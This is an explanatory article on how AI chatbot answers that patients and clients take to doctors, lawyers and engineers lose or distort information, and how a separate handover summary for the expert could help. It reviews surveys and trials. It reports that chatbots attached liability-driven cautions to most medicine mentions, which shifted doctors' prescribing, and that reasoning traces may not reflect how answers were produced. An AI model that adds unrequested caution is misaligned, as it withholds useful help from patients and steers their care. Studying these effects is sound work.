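# Designing AI outputs that a layperson will take to a professional

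## What happens when a layperson takes an AI answer to a professional?

People who ask an AI chatbot medical, legal or technical questions often take the answer to a professional. A patient might show a doctor a summary on a phone, or a client might email a lawyer a contract that a chatbot drafted. The professional must decide how much to rely on the text, often within minutes and without having taken part in the conversation that produced it. How an AI system should write for these professionals is a fairly new question. Much of what is relevant to it is older work on how clinicians hand over patients, how lawyers check what they sign and how engineers review each other's designs.

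*A Houston Methodist physician wants patients using ChatGPT Health* (Benton, 2026) reports that when a patient mentions that an AI tool gave a different diagnosis, Jordan Dale, a hospital physician and chief health AI officer at Houston Methodist Hospital in Texas, reads the questions the patient asked it. Sometimes the patient forgot to list all their medications. Sometimes Dale goes on to ask whether the pain stops during a particular movement. He says patients tend to give the AI only the "snippet" that was easy to type, so he would rather have them walk him through the exchange than present him with its result. The chatbot may have answered the patient's question well, but Dale cannot tell whether it was the right question until he sees it.

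### Three parties in a line

A layperson, meaning a patient, client or other non-expert, gets an output from an AI system and takes it to a professional. This receiving expert is the doctor, lawyer, engineer or software maintainer who is responsible for the next decision.

In two simpler arrangements, the person who acts on the AI's answer is also the one who asked for it. When a chatbot advises only the layperson, that person may be unable to judge the medicine but knows what they typed and can ask again. When an AI tool advises only the expert, as with diagnostic software that a hospital buys for its staff, the doctor chooses what to enter and has the training to notice a bad answer. When a patient takes a chatbot's answer to a doctor, only the doctor can judge the answer, but the doctor does not know what the patient typed to get it.

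An AI answer depends heavily on the layperson's description, which is ambiguous in ways that only an expert would think to clear up. The New York Times' *A.I. Is Making Doctors Answer a Question* (2026) gives an example from Lee Schwamm, a neurologist at Yale School of Medicine. A patient reports waking up dizzy, with a "dead" arm and trouble speaking. "Dizzy" could mean close to fainting or that the room is spinning. A dead arm could be numb or weak, and people with a partly paralysed arm may call it numb. A doctor in the room can ask what the patient means, or prick the arm with a pin. If a chatbot has already turned "dead" into "numbness" in a summary, the doctor who reads it has no sign that there was anything to ask.

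The chain can also have more than three parties. Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft analysed more than 500,000 conversations with its Copilot chatbot from January 2026 and found that one in seven personal health queries concerned someone other than the user, such as a child, parent or partner. In those cases, someone other than the patient describes the symptoms to the AI.

*先问AI再看医生* (2026), an article in the Chinese business newspaper 经济观察报, describes the mother of a three-year-old with asthma who typed four terms into an AI tool, "allergy", "asthma", "cough", and "coughing and wheezing at night". Within seconds it returned "acute attack of bronchial asthma", which largely repeated one of her terms, and suggested nebuliser treatment and observation. The mother asked Li Lan, head of paediatrics at a provincial hospital in Zhejiang, eastern China, for the matching prescription. Through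 a stethoscope, Li heard moist crackles in the child's lungs, a sign of pneumonia that wasn't among the terms the mother had typed, and proposed a chest X-ray. The mother declined because the AI's answer had been clear. Two days later the child had a high fever, and a scan showed inflammation across both lungs. This is a single anecdote told from the doctor's side, so it can't show how often such things happen.

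The advice the mother took to the paediatrician was written for her. A layperson needs plain words, a sense of how urgent the matter is, and a next step. A paediatrician wants to know when the cough began, which drugs the child takes and at what dose, what the temperature was, and which symptoms the parent looked for and did not find. An explanation of what a nebuliser does helps the parent but wastes the paediatrician's time. These different needs are the reason for a handover document, an AI-written text for the receiving expert that is separate from the AI's advice to the layperson.

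Dale comes close to asking for the full transcript of the conversation, but transcripts are long, so a separate handover document is still useful. 中央社's *拿15頁ChatGPT看診！AI比醫師可信？* (2026), a Taiwanese news-agency item that retells earlier press reports, describes a new patient who brought a spine doctor an MRI report and about 15 pages of ChatGPT conversation with the key passages highlighted. The patient believed that the AI had found the cause of the numbness in their feet, wanted treatment on that basis, and was unwilling to go through further questions or a physical examination. The pages contained everything the patient had typed, which is what Dale looks for, but finding it would have taken up much of an ordinary appointment, and the highlighted passages were the ones that had impressed the patient. A doctor can read a half-page summary at once but cannot see from it what the patient asked.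 Much of the difficulty in designing a handover document is keeping it short while still showing what the patient asked.

### What the expert needs to know about a statement

Suppose an AI answer says "Numbness in the left foot, caused by a slipped disc." Before relying on it, a doctor would want to know where each part came from. Provenance is the record of that origin, which may be the layperson's own words, a document such as a scan report, a measurement, an outside source such as a medical guideline, or the model's inference. The patient presumably reported the numbness, and the slipped disc may come from the scan, but "caused by" is an inference, and the sentence is worded as if all three had the same origin.

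Even when patients describe their symptoms themselves, the doctor may not know that an AI influenced the description. Healthcasts, a site for clinicians, relates an ophthalmologist's story of a patient who complained of "a curtain cutting across their visual field". This is a classic description of a detached retina, and the doctor thought it was an odd thing for a real patient to say. The examination was normal. The patient then admitted to exaggerating some milder, passing disturbances because ChatGPT had suggested a detached retina and the patient was afraid the doctor would miss it. The patient had presented the phrase as a firsthand account, but the chatbot seems to have strongly influenced it.

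The time and effort an expert needs to check a statement vary enormously from one sentence to the next. A doctor can compare a drug name with the pharmacy record in moments. *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) gives an example from a dentist whose patients arrive already worried about the bill. When a chatbot looks at a photograph of someone's teeth and calls a dark spot a cavity, a dentist can examine the tooth and may find only staining. The claim about the slipped disc takes more work to check. As the Taiwanese item explains, the doctor has to establish exactly where the numbness is and test muscle strength and reflexes before saying whether an abnormality on the scan produces the symptom.

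An expert who cannot check everything will rely on how confident the text sounds, which works only if that confidence matches the text's accuracy. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and how often the statements prove right. If a system attaches "80% likely" to a hundred diagnoses and about eighty turn out correct, it is well calibrated at that level; if only fifty do, it is overconfident. Calibration can only be measured across many statements, so a doctor cannot judge it from one document. Uncertainty disclosure means telling the reader how likely a statement is to be wrong and what would change it. "Probably the disc, but weakness in both legs would point elsewhere" discloses more than a percentage does, because it includes a sign the doctor can check for.

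Many current models also produce a reasoning trace, the steps a model writes out on the way to its answer. An expert might hope to check the answer by reading these steps, but whether that works depends on the trace's faithfulness, the degree to which it reflects what actually produced the answer. A model can write plausible steps that had little to do with how it reached its answer.

### How many people do this

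Two surveys found that about a third of American adults ask chatbots about their health. KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults in late February and early March and found that 32% had used AI for health information or advice in the past year. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults in June, in which 34% used chatbots for health and 25% used them to work out what was causing symptoms.

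The number who then take the answer to a doctor is much harder to estimate. In the KFF poll, 29% of adults had used AI for physical health, and 58% of those said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider. That is about 17% of all adults, or one in six. The figure is better read as an upper limit, since following up with a doctor does not mean showing them the answer or even mentioning the chatbot. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* (Raynes and Maese) describes a survey of more than 5,500 US adults that Gallup ran with the non-profit West Health in late 2025. Among people who had used AI for health in the previous 30 days, 59% said they used it to research on their own before seeing a doctor and 56% to research afterwards, though some of this research presumably never reached a doctor.

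Surveys that ask directly about bringing AI output to a visit give higher figures, but their samples call for more caution. In a survey of 1,333 people published in August 2026 by China Youth Daily's survey centre and an online questionnaire platform, 69.7% said they take AI suggestions to a doctor to discuss. However, 92% of the respondents had used AI to look up an illness or get advice about care, which suggests they were far keener on the technology than ordinary patients. The survey can therefore hardly support 经济观察报's interpretation that the figure represents nearly seven in ten of the people who walk into a consulting room.

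Wolters Kluwer's *Patients are using AI to drive more engaged conversations* reports that 42% of patients frequently or very frequently bring AI-generated information to appointments. Wolters Kluwer sells reference software to clinicians, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Its figure is also hard to reconcile with a KFF poll in which 80% of adults had sought health information or advice from a professional in the past year and 32% had used AI. Even if all the AI users had also consulted a professional, they would make up only 40% of the adults who did, and many of them would not bring AI-generated information to any appointment, let alone frequently. Wolters Kluwer's sample probably included a disproportionate number of heavy AI users.

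Doctors' reports point the same way, but they measure how many providers see AI summaries rather than how many patients bring them. In a survey of 211 US providers by Tebra, a company that sells software to medical practices, 38% said patients regularly bring summaries generated by ChatGPT, according to eMarketer's *ChatGPT is showing up in patient appointments, healthcare providers report*. If one patient in fifty brings a summary, a doctor who sees a hundred patients a week will see two every week. The practice can therefore be routine for doctors but unusual among patients, and on present evidence that is the safest description of it in the United States.

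Most clinicians say they review the AI answers patients bring them. In the Wolters Kluwer survey, 56% said they review the information and explain how it fits with the evidence-based resources they use, and another 31% said they review it and work it into the discussion. Patients reported slightly less attention, with 59% saying the clinician welcomed the material and engaged with it and 19% saying the clinician acknowledged it without discussing it further. Even allowing for some exaggeration by clinicians, many already spend part of the visit checking AI answers.

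### What the products offer

The companies behind the large chatbots now advertise appointment preparation as a reason to connect one's medical records. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (July 2026) says that ChatGPT can summarise what has changed since the last appointment, and quotes an early user who had it create summaries to share with a physical therapist or trainer. It also warns that connected records may be out of date, for example by listing a medication the patient has stopped taking. A summary based on such a list would pass the error on to the next reader. OpenAI's current help page, *Health in ChatGPT*, mentions preparing questions for an appointment but does not describe an export made for clinicians. It also states that ChatGPT cannot write anything into a provider's records, so the patient has to take the text to the doctor.

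Microsoft's *Introducing Copilot Health* (Gross, Hames and colleagues, 2026) similarly promises users that they will "arrive prepared, with the right questions", and says that answers include citations with links to the source material. These links show where general medical claims come from, but not whether a symptom in the text came from the patient or the model. Microsoft's *About Copilot Health* describes the product's health profile as a high-level summary and "not a formal or complete health record". Anthropic likewise says that US subscribers on its paid plans can connect their medical records to its chatbot Claude, which can then summarise their history and prepare questions for appointments.

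Symptom checkers, an older type of product, come closer to producing a handover document. Ada asks the user a series of questions, then gives a report listing all present and absent findings, the most likely conditions, and how urgently to seek care for each. Ada's *How do I export my assessment?* explains how to turn a saved assessment into a PDF. A free-form chat tends to leave out the absent findings. If a summary does not mention fever, the doctor cannot know whether the patient had none or was never asked.

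Some services instead provide both the AI and the professional. CMS's *Doctronic*, a listing by the US agency that runs Medicare, describes a chatbot that gathers a user's medical records. The same company has licensed physicians, who can view those records when they see the user.

The American Medical Association suggests a more modest use. In *Four AI prompts to help prepare for your doctor's appointment*, Henry recommends asking a chatbot which questions the doctor is likely to ask, so that the patient can think about the answers beforehand, and having it create a symptom tracker to share with the doctor. For a digestive complaint, the tracker might be a spreadsheet for the location, severity and time of day of the pain. Because the chatbot supplies only the empty columns, the doctor knows that every entry came from the patient, but gets no help interpreting the entries.

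### Why medicine, law and engineering belong together

All the figures and products above are medical, as are most of the controlled trials, though the trials mainly test tools that hospitals or researchers run, not printouts from consumer chatbots. Experts in law and engineering are in much the same position as doctors when they receive an AI answer. A lawyer who signs a court filing is responsible to the court for its citations, including any that came from a client's chatbot. An engineer who approves a design is responsible for it no matter who did the first calculation, and a software maintainer who accepts a change has to deal with any problems it causes.

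Each profession also had ways of checking other people's work long before chatbots. Doctors going off shift hand over their patients in a set order, and the doctors coming on can examine them again. Lawyers look up the cases that an opponent or a junior colleague cites. Engineers check one another's calculations, and software maintainers ask for a test that fails before the change and passes after it. Some of these checks take much longer than others. A maintainer may be able to run a test in seconds. A lawyer can usually find out within minutes whether a cited case exists, but needs longer to read it and see whether it supports the argument. A doctor sometimes has to wait days for a laboratory result or for clearer signs of the illness to appear.

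## What is lost or changed before the expert sees it?

Before a patient sees a doctor, information can be lost when the patient describes the problem to a chatbot, and again when the patient takes away its answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured both losses. In the study, 1,298 adults in the UK read medical scenarios and responded as though they had fallen ill at home.

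Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a bleed around the brain, and agreed on the right level of care for each, from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions each scenario might involve. Participants used either one of three AI models or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted health website. They then chose a level of care and named the conditions behind their choice. An answer counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list.

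The models did very well when the researchers pasted in the full scenario, but much worse when a participant described it.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Participants who had talked to these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high for people without a model. The two groups did about equally well at choosing the level of care. Participants with a model chose correctly in fewer than 44.2% of cases, while the models alone did so in 48.8% to 64.7%.

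Averaged over the three models, about 26 percentage points are lost between the scenario and the conversation, and at least another 34 between the conversation and the participant's answer. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts to find out why. In 16, the participant's first message gave only part of the relevant information. Seven of those participants mentioned further symptoms later, and the other nine never did. Forgetfulness is unlikely to explain this, since the participants had the scenario in writing. The scenarios also included irrelevant details about diet, habits and past illnesses, and a layperson has no good way of telling which details matter.

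The models also caused some of the loss. One built its reply around the words "Saudi Arabia", which were not central to the case. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain bleed in very similar terms, but one was told to lie down in a dark room while the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

The loss at the end of the conversation has a different cause, which is that the patient has to remember the model's suggestions and choose between them. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did barely better than if they had chosen from the suggestions at random. A handover document could avoid much of this loss by giving the suggestions directly to the doctor. Most of them would be wrong, but a doctor is far better placed than the patient to sort them. The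 document could not restore a symptom that the patient never typed, so omission is the more serious problem for its designer.

### Do newer models lose less?

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and the three models they tested are now old. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with 2026 models. The closest study is Google's much larger *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), in which 13,917 Fitbit app users described their own symptoms to an AI agent. The researchers randomly assigned them to five versions of the agent, all built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version let the user lead the conversation, as an ordinary chatbot does, and the other four questioned the user.

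Some participants later reported a diagnosis from a health professional, and the researchers checked whether it was among the agent's top five suggestions. The versions that asked questions were 27.57% more accurate on average than the one that did not. It made little difference whether they asked the standard questions that medical students learn (77.5% accuracy) or chose their own (72.1%). These figures are not directly comparable with Bean and colleagues' 34.5%, because they are based on the agent's own list of five, whereas Bean and colleagues scored what people could name after the conversation. They also depend on patients reporting their diagnoses correctly. The study does support the claim that users still leave out useful facts about real illnesses, and that questions recover some of them.

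Current models often give advice before they ask questions. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) ran four scripted conversations through recent OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models in July 2026. Each script opened with a short, harmless-sounding message and revealed the danger later. In 9 of the 12 conversations, the model's first reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions.

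One script began "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning". The patient was a diabetic who had skipped an insulin injection, which together with vomiting can point to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. None of the three models asked about chronic illness or regular medication in its first reply. All three recognised the danger once they were told about the missed injection, so they evidently had the medical knowledge but lacked that fact about the patient. Ambiguous wording also caused a problem when a 60-year-old with stomach pain typed that he was going to "drink and sleep", and one model assumed he meant water and recommended small sips.

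Four scripts, each run once per model and condition, cannot show how often this happens. But doctors also rely heavily on the history a patient gives. Hua and colleagues cite a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis doctors reached from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

High scores on written test cases are weak evidence about this problem, because somebody has already gathered the facts. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from early 2026 on how urgently the patient needed care in 60 cases. The models chose an acceptable level of urgency about 80% of the time. The cases included exact durations and counts of inhaler use, and half of them gave vital signs or laboratory values, which few patients would think to type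 or even know.

Information can also go missing when advice is conditional. In the same study, 60% of the models' free-text answers in the four clearest emergencies made the more urgent advice depend on something the patient had to check or report. For example, an answer might recommend seeing a doctor today, but going straight to an emergency department if a home blood test is abnormal. If the patient remembers only "see a doctor today", or a summary keeps only that, the doctor will not know there was a test to ask about.

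### The wording of the question

Patients also influence an answer by how they ask for it. *What's Up, Doc?* (Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 11,000 health conversations from public chatbot logs. About 23% of the messages asking about treatment contained a leading question, such as whether a particular drug would work for the user's condition rather than which treatment would be best. Many of these questions are harmless, since the drug may well be the right one, but two clinicians reviewed 75 of them and agreed that 18 (24%) asked about an inappropriate treatment.

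More than half of the conversations consisted of a single exchange, so the chatbot received no further information. In others, the user gave an important fact late. One user asked how to lower a laboratory value and only afterwards mentioned that a clinician had said it was genetic and that nothing could be done about it. A doctor who saw only the first answer would be reading advice for a different problem.

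In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.1, the same summaries of clinical trials and asked about them in opposite ways, for example "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?". The two answers reached the same conclusion 72.0% of the time. When the researchers asked the positive question twice, the answers agreed 76.2% of the time. Opposite wording therefore reduced agreement by a modest four points or so, though the effect grew when the simulated user kept pressing the same view over several messages. Two answers to the same question disagreed 23.8% of the time, a much larger problem that a doctor looking at one printout cannot see.

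Other people's opinions can affect the AI's answer too. Hua and colleagues cite a test of ChatGPT Health in which adding a remark from family or friends that played down the symptoms changed the recommended urgency in borderline cases, mostly towards less urgent care. If a summary reports the recommendation but omits the remark, the doctor can't see the reason for the recommendation.

### How a chatbot's caution reaches the prescription

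The studies so far stop before the patient meets a doctor. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, studied the visit itself in an experiment at a large public hospital in Sichuan, south-western China, in June and early July 2025. When patients booked online with one of 117 doctors, the system randomly decided whether to send them a link to a medical chatbot. The comparison covers 11,666 completed visits, and the same doctors saw patients with and without access.

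The chatbot attached a caution to 69.7% of its mentions of ordinary medicines, 87.6% for antibiotics and 90.8% for traditional Chinese medicine, but it recommended diagnostic tests without any caution 94.5% of the time. Patients seldom raised either subject themselves. They mentioned medicines in 11.4% of their messages, while the chatbot mentioned them in 58.9% of its replies, and the gap for tests was about as wide.

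The doctors' decisions moved in the same direction. Among patients with access to the chatbot, the share of visits that ended in a prescription was 4.6 percentage points lower (the average was 87%), and the share that included a diagnostic test was 2.7 points higher (the average was 23%). Prescriptions of both antibiotics and traditional Chinese medicine fell. Total spending did not change detectably. The results don't show whether patients were better or worse off, since some of the prescriptions that were not written may have been unnecessary and others useful.

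These figures come from an intention-to-treat comparison, which counts all patients according to what the researchers offered them, whether or not they used it. Most patients ignored the link, and they used the chatbot before only 998 of 5,828 visits (17.1%). Those who did use it were younger, more often male and employed, and more often new to the hospital, so they might have received fewer prescriptions anyway. Comparing patients by what they were offered keeps the two groups alike, but it dilutes the measured effect of the chatbot.

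If the offer made no difference to patients who ignored it, the whole fall of 4.6 points came from the 17.1% who used the chatbot, which implies a fall of about 27 points among them (4.6 / 0.171). The same calculation gives a rise of about 16 points in testing. These effects are very large, but they apply only to the sort of patient who takes up such an offer. The setting may also have enlarged them, because consultations at the hospital last about nine minutes and patients see specialists without a family doctor to advise them first.

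Chen and colleagues attribute the chatbot's caution to its developers' fear of liability. A company that recommends a drug risks blame if the drug does harm, whereas the cost of an unnecessary test falls on the patient or the health system. They note that OpenAI's published guidelines at the time listed protecting the company from legal harm among their aims. They also gave six other models the patients' opening messages, and all six recommended tests far more freely than medicines. The share of medicines that the models recommended without a caution varied from 10% to 56%, and Chen and colleagues argue that the models would not differ so much if they reflected only medical evidence.

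That is good evidence that developers' choices affect the advice, but weaker evidence about their motives. Caution about antibiotics is medically sound when a chatbot cannot examine the patient. Some of the variation comes from the scoring, which counted GPT-4o's frequent remark that a doctor "may prescribe" something as a recommendation without caution.

Whatever the motive, the caution can affect the prescription only through the patient. The effects were concentrated among doctors who described themselves as open to patients' input and largely absent among those who stressed their own authority. This is consistent with patients asking for a test or hesitating over a drug, and receptive doctors going along with them. Some doctors may instead have ordered extra tests to protect themselves against better-informed patients, but then the more authoritarian doctors would probably have done so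 too. The researchers used hospital records and surveys, so they could only infer what patients said to their doctors.

In the survey of doctors, 24.8% of those who had seen patients with chatbot access said their patients described symptoms very clearly, compared with 19.4% of the other doctors. The doctors who had seen patients with chatbot access also rated their patients' compliance 5.7 points lower. Only 171 doctors answered, so neither difference is precise. Patients offered the chatbot were also less likely to say they intended to follow the doctor's advice fully (84.5%, compared with about 90% of the rest), but only 13% of patients responded. The hospital's records showed no difference in whether patients bought their medicines or had their tests. The chatbot may therefore have made patients more doubtful without changing what they did after the visit.

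### What patients keep to themselves

A doctor can allow for a chatbot's influence only if the patient mentions it. In Chen and colleagues' survey, 80.6% of the patients who said they had used the chatbot also said they had told the doctor, so about one in five had not. The true share who don't tell the doctor may be higher, because people willing to answer a survey may also be more willing to talk about the chatbot.

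Patients do not always use what they have prepared, either. In another Google study, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), people prepared for a medical appointment with a chatbot that drew up a list of topics to raise. In a follow-up survey two weeks later, 59 people said they had seen a clinician, and 42 of them had brought up the topics. The other 17 may have run out of time, changed their minds or found that the clinician had already covered everything.

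Patients sometimes withhold facts from a chatbot deliberately. One of Bean and colleagues' participants appears to have done this in order to test the model's suggestions against those facts later. This is a reasonable way to check a chatbot, but a summary of that conversation would omit the facts the patient thought most telling. Much less is known about patients who edit an AI answer or show a doctor only the part they agree with. The Taiwanese patient who highlighted passages in 15 pages of ChatGPT conversation is one example, but nobody seems to have measured how common such editing or selection is.

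### Asking for what is missing

The best-supported remedy, based mainly on Breda and colleagues' results, is for the AI to ask questions before it answers. Users seem willing to accept the delay. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports four small studies, with 163 participants in total, in which people valued a chatbot that asked about their circumstances first, even when they had to wait several turns for an answer.

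Tan and colleagues compared a chatbot that followed a set sequence of preparation steps with a plain one built on the same model. Clinicians who reviewed the conversations judged that the chatbot had gathered sufficiently complete background information in 74.6% of cases with the structured version and 63.9% with the plain one. For the final summary, the figures were 93.7% and 85.5%. About 42% of conversations ended early with either version, so the structure did not drive more people away. But the reviewers saw only the conversation, so they could not know about a medicine or an old illness that the patient didn't mention. Tan and colleagues note that the tool collected just enough background to prepare the patient, and that a tool meant to pass information to a clinician might have to question the patient for longer.

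A model can ask more questions and still miss the important one. Hua and colleagues repeated their scripted conversations with a short instruction that told the models to ask first, correct risky plans, and give the patient a summary to read to a clinician. With the instruction, no first reply gave home-care advice, and 10 of 12 conversations included a summary, up from none. The researchers then replaced the script with a simulated patient, played by another AI model, who disclosed medical facts only when asked. In the vomiting case, the patient's diabetes came up before the script forced its disclosure in one of three conversations without the instruction and in none of the three with it.

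Real patients may be harder to question than simulated ones. When Bean and colleagues replaced their human participants with an AI model, the model named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the humans had. Its results also did not predict which scenarios people would find difficult. A system that performs well with simulated patients therefore still needs a trial with real ones.

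A document can at least state what is missing. For the diabetic patient, Hua and colleagues' model summary ends with a note that nobody has yet assessed blood sugar or ketones, the acids that build up in ketoacidosis. Such a note takes the doctor a second to read and shows what to do next. But it works only for gaps the AI has noticed. A fixed list of basic items, such as regular medicines, long-term illnesses, allergies and possible pregnancy, with "not asked" printed beside any the conversation didn't cover, would also expose some of the gaps the AI has not noticed. It would flag the medication lists that Dale, in Benton's article, found missing from his patients' chats.

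### Letting the patient correct the summary

An AI can change facts even when told not to. Fraile Navarro and colleagues told a model to rewrite 60 of their test cases in everyday language, so that they would sound like real patients, without adding or removing any facts. A doctor who compared the results with the originals found that eight had changed in content or urgency. Four had softened the signs of urgency, two had weakened the link in time between symptoms and test results, one had switched the speaker to a relative, and one had added a statement that the patient had no laboratory results. A handover summary usually turns everyday language into medical terms instead, but there is little reason to expect fewer changes in that direction.

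The obvious safeguard is to have the patient read the summary before the doctor does. Patients know when the pain began, which pills they have stopped taking and whether they said "numb" or "weak". Bean and colleagues saw some participants steer a conversation away from a model's mistakes, which suggests that laypeople can catch certain errors. But no trial seems to have compared summaries before and after patients corrected them, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

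Patients are also unlikely to catch some errors. Someone who did not think to mention diabetes while vomiting may well not notice that the summary leaves it out. A patient's general approval is not much of a check either. Tan and colleagues found no significant correlation between how patients rated their preparation and how clinicians rated the same conversations. A button marked "looks good" would probably collect that kind of approval. It would be better to ask about particular facts, for instance "You said the pain started on Tuesday and that you take no regular medicines. Is that right?" Such questions work best when the text separates the patient's statements from the model's conclusions, because the patient can vouch only for their own statements.

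A patient who is afraid of being dismissed can make the symptoms sound worse when correcting the summary. The patient with the "curtain" across their vision did this even without a summary. Keeping the original wording next to the corrected version would let the doctor see what had changed and ask about it.

### Separating the facts from the advice

Some systems already write two texts from one conversation. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) describes an experimental tool for emergency triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. The tool gives the patient a recommendation about care and writes a separate summary for the clinician in SBAR (situation, background, assessment, recommendation), a common format for clinical handovers. Separate trials test whether doctors make better decisions with summaries that a tool writes directly for them.

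The Sichuan experiment gives another reason for the separation. A warning against taking antibiotics without a prescription is sensible advice for a patient at home. It doesn't help a doctor decide whether to prescribe them, but the doctor does need to know that the patient has read it and may be reluctant to take them. The handover document can record this in one line, for example "The chatbot advised caution with antibiotics and suggested a blood test." The doctor can then explain why the drug is needed or agree that it isn't, and can see that the idea of a test came from the chatbot rather than the patient.

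## Do experts work better when they receive an AI-written summary?

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial closest to a patient handing a doctor an AI-written document. The trial tested PreA, a chatbot that questions patients in the waiting room and writes a report for the specialist they are about to see. It ran at two teaching hospitals in western China between February and April 2025. As in the Sichuan experiment, patients often reach the specialist without seeing a family doctor first, so there may be no referral letter.

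The analysis covers 2,069 patients and 111 specialists in 24 fields of medicine. The researchers randomly assigned patients to use PreA on their own, to use it with help from staff, or to see the doctor without it. The two PreA groups had almost the same results, which suggests that most patients could use it without help.

Patients chatted with PreA by text or voice for about three and a half minutes on average, over about nine exchanges. The report then gave the patient's main complaint, symptoms, medical history and family history, along with a brief summary, suggested tests and treatment recommendations. PreA also listed one to three possible diagnoses, which doctors call a differential diagnosis, with the evidence for and against each. The developers included the evidence against each condition to reduce anchoring, or giving too much weight to the first conclusion one sees.

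The doctor read the report on the patient's phone just before the consultation. Tao and colleagues chose this setup so that doctors could not copy the text straight into their notes, but it also makes the trial resemble an ordinary visit in which a patient shows the doctor text on a phone. An important difference from being shown a consumer chatbot's output is that these doctors had agreed to take part and knew that every report came from the same tool in the same format.

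### How much time did the report save?

Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who used PreA on their own, 28.7% less than the 4.41 minutes for patients who did not use it. These figures exclude the time doctors spent reading beforehand, which was 15 seconds for a PreA report and about 4 seconds for the sheet they received about the other patients.

| Doctor's time per patient | With PreA | Without PreA |
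|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0.25 min | 0.07 min |
| Consultation | 3.14 min | 4.41 min |
| Total | 3.39 min | 4.48 min |

The net saving is 1.09 minutes per patient, or 24% of the doctor's time. Fifteen seconds is hardly enough to read a full medical history, so the doctors presumably picked out a few lines. Some may have looked at the phone again while talking to the patient, but the consultation time would already include that.

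Each patient spent 3.51 minutes with the chatbot to save the doctor 1.09 minutes. In a commentary on the trial, *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Basu (2026) describes the saving as partly a transfer of effort from doctors to patients. The extra effort was probably a small burden for most patients, since people seeing the participating doctors waited an average of 34 minutes anyway. It would be a greater burden for someone who finds it hard to use a phone or describe symptoms in writing.

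Participating doctors also saw more patients per shift than similar colleagues who were not in the trial (28.5 compared with 24.8). The researchers matched the two groups on speciality, seniority and the timing of the shift, but did not assign doctors at random, so the participants may have been faster or busier anyway. The time saved could explain the difference only if each doctor saw all their PreA patients in a single shift. About 1,380 patients used PreA, an average of 12 per doctor over the whole trial. At 1.09 minutes saved per patient, each doctor gained about 13 and a half minutes, which is enough for three or four more patients in one shift but too little if spread over several.

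The time such a report would save in longer visits is also hard to estimate. Basu cites a review of 67 countries in which average consultations ranged from under one minute to more than 22. In a 20-minute visit, a fixed saving of 65 seconds would be about 5%, whereas a saving of 28.7% would be nearly six minutes. A doctor with 20 minutes may also prefer to use any time saved to ask more questions or explain the treatment. The visit would then be no shorter, but it might be better. And shortening a four-minute visit may not be good for the patient.

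### A report compared with almost nothing

The largest improvement in the trial was in what Tao and colleagues call care coordination. Doctors rated how helpful the report was for the patient's care on a scale from 1 to 5, and their ratings averaged 1.73 without PreA and 3.69 with it. However, the sheet for patients who had not used PreA gave only their age and sex, so almost any medical history would have scored better, perhaps even a patient's handwritten list of symptoms and medicines.

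The comparison reflects practice at these hospitals, where specialists often know nothing about a new patient. It shows that doctors there find a report with a patient's history more helpful than almost no information, but not that an AI-written report is better than a nurse's note or a paper questionnaire. The doctors could easily tell a full report from two lines about age and sex, so their opinion of AI may have influenced their ratings. Basu considers consultation time the most reliable of the main results, because it came from electronic records rather than from people who knew which patients had used PreA.

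At the end of their shifts, 72 of the 111 doctors (65%) rated PreA useful or very useful for their decisions. Of those 72, 63 named the suggested diagnoses among the things they valued most, and 56 named the collection of the history. These ratings don't measure whether the diagnoses affected the doctors' own judgement. Only 60 of the 111 doctors thought that PreA reduced their workload. The rest may not have noticed a saving of about a minute per patient, or may have used that minute on the next patient.

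Tao and colleagues also had physicians compare a sample of PreA reports with the notes that doctors wrote after the visits. On a five-point scale, the reports scored higher than the notes for history (4.73 compared with 2.93) and diagnosis (4.49 compared with 2.49). This is weak evidence that the reports were more accurate. The comparison included cases in which the doctor had written no note, and specialists who see a patient every four minutes write brief notes. The raters also came from the panel that had assessed PreA's reports during its development, using the same criteria of completeness, appropriateness and clinical relevance. The developers had revised PreA whenever a report scored below 3, so it had already been tuned to this kind of assessment.

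PreA ran on GPT-4o mini, a small, old OpenAI model, and a current model might take a better history. Basu adds that the developers are discussing commercial licences for PreA, which gives them an interest in a good result.

### Did the report help, or the conversation?

PreA could have shortened consultations in two ways. Doctors may have learned from the report what they would otherwise have had to ask. The patients had also just spent several minutes describing their symptoms and answering questions, so they may have explained themselves better, even to a doctor who never read the report. The trial cannot separate these effects, because everyone who used the chatbot also had a report.

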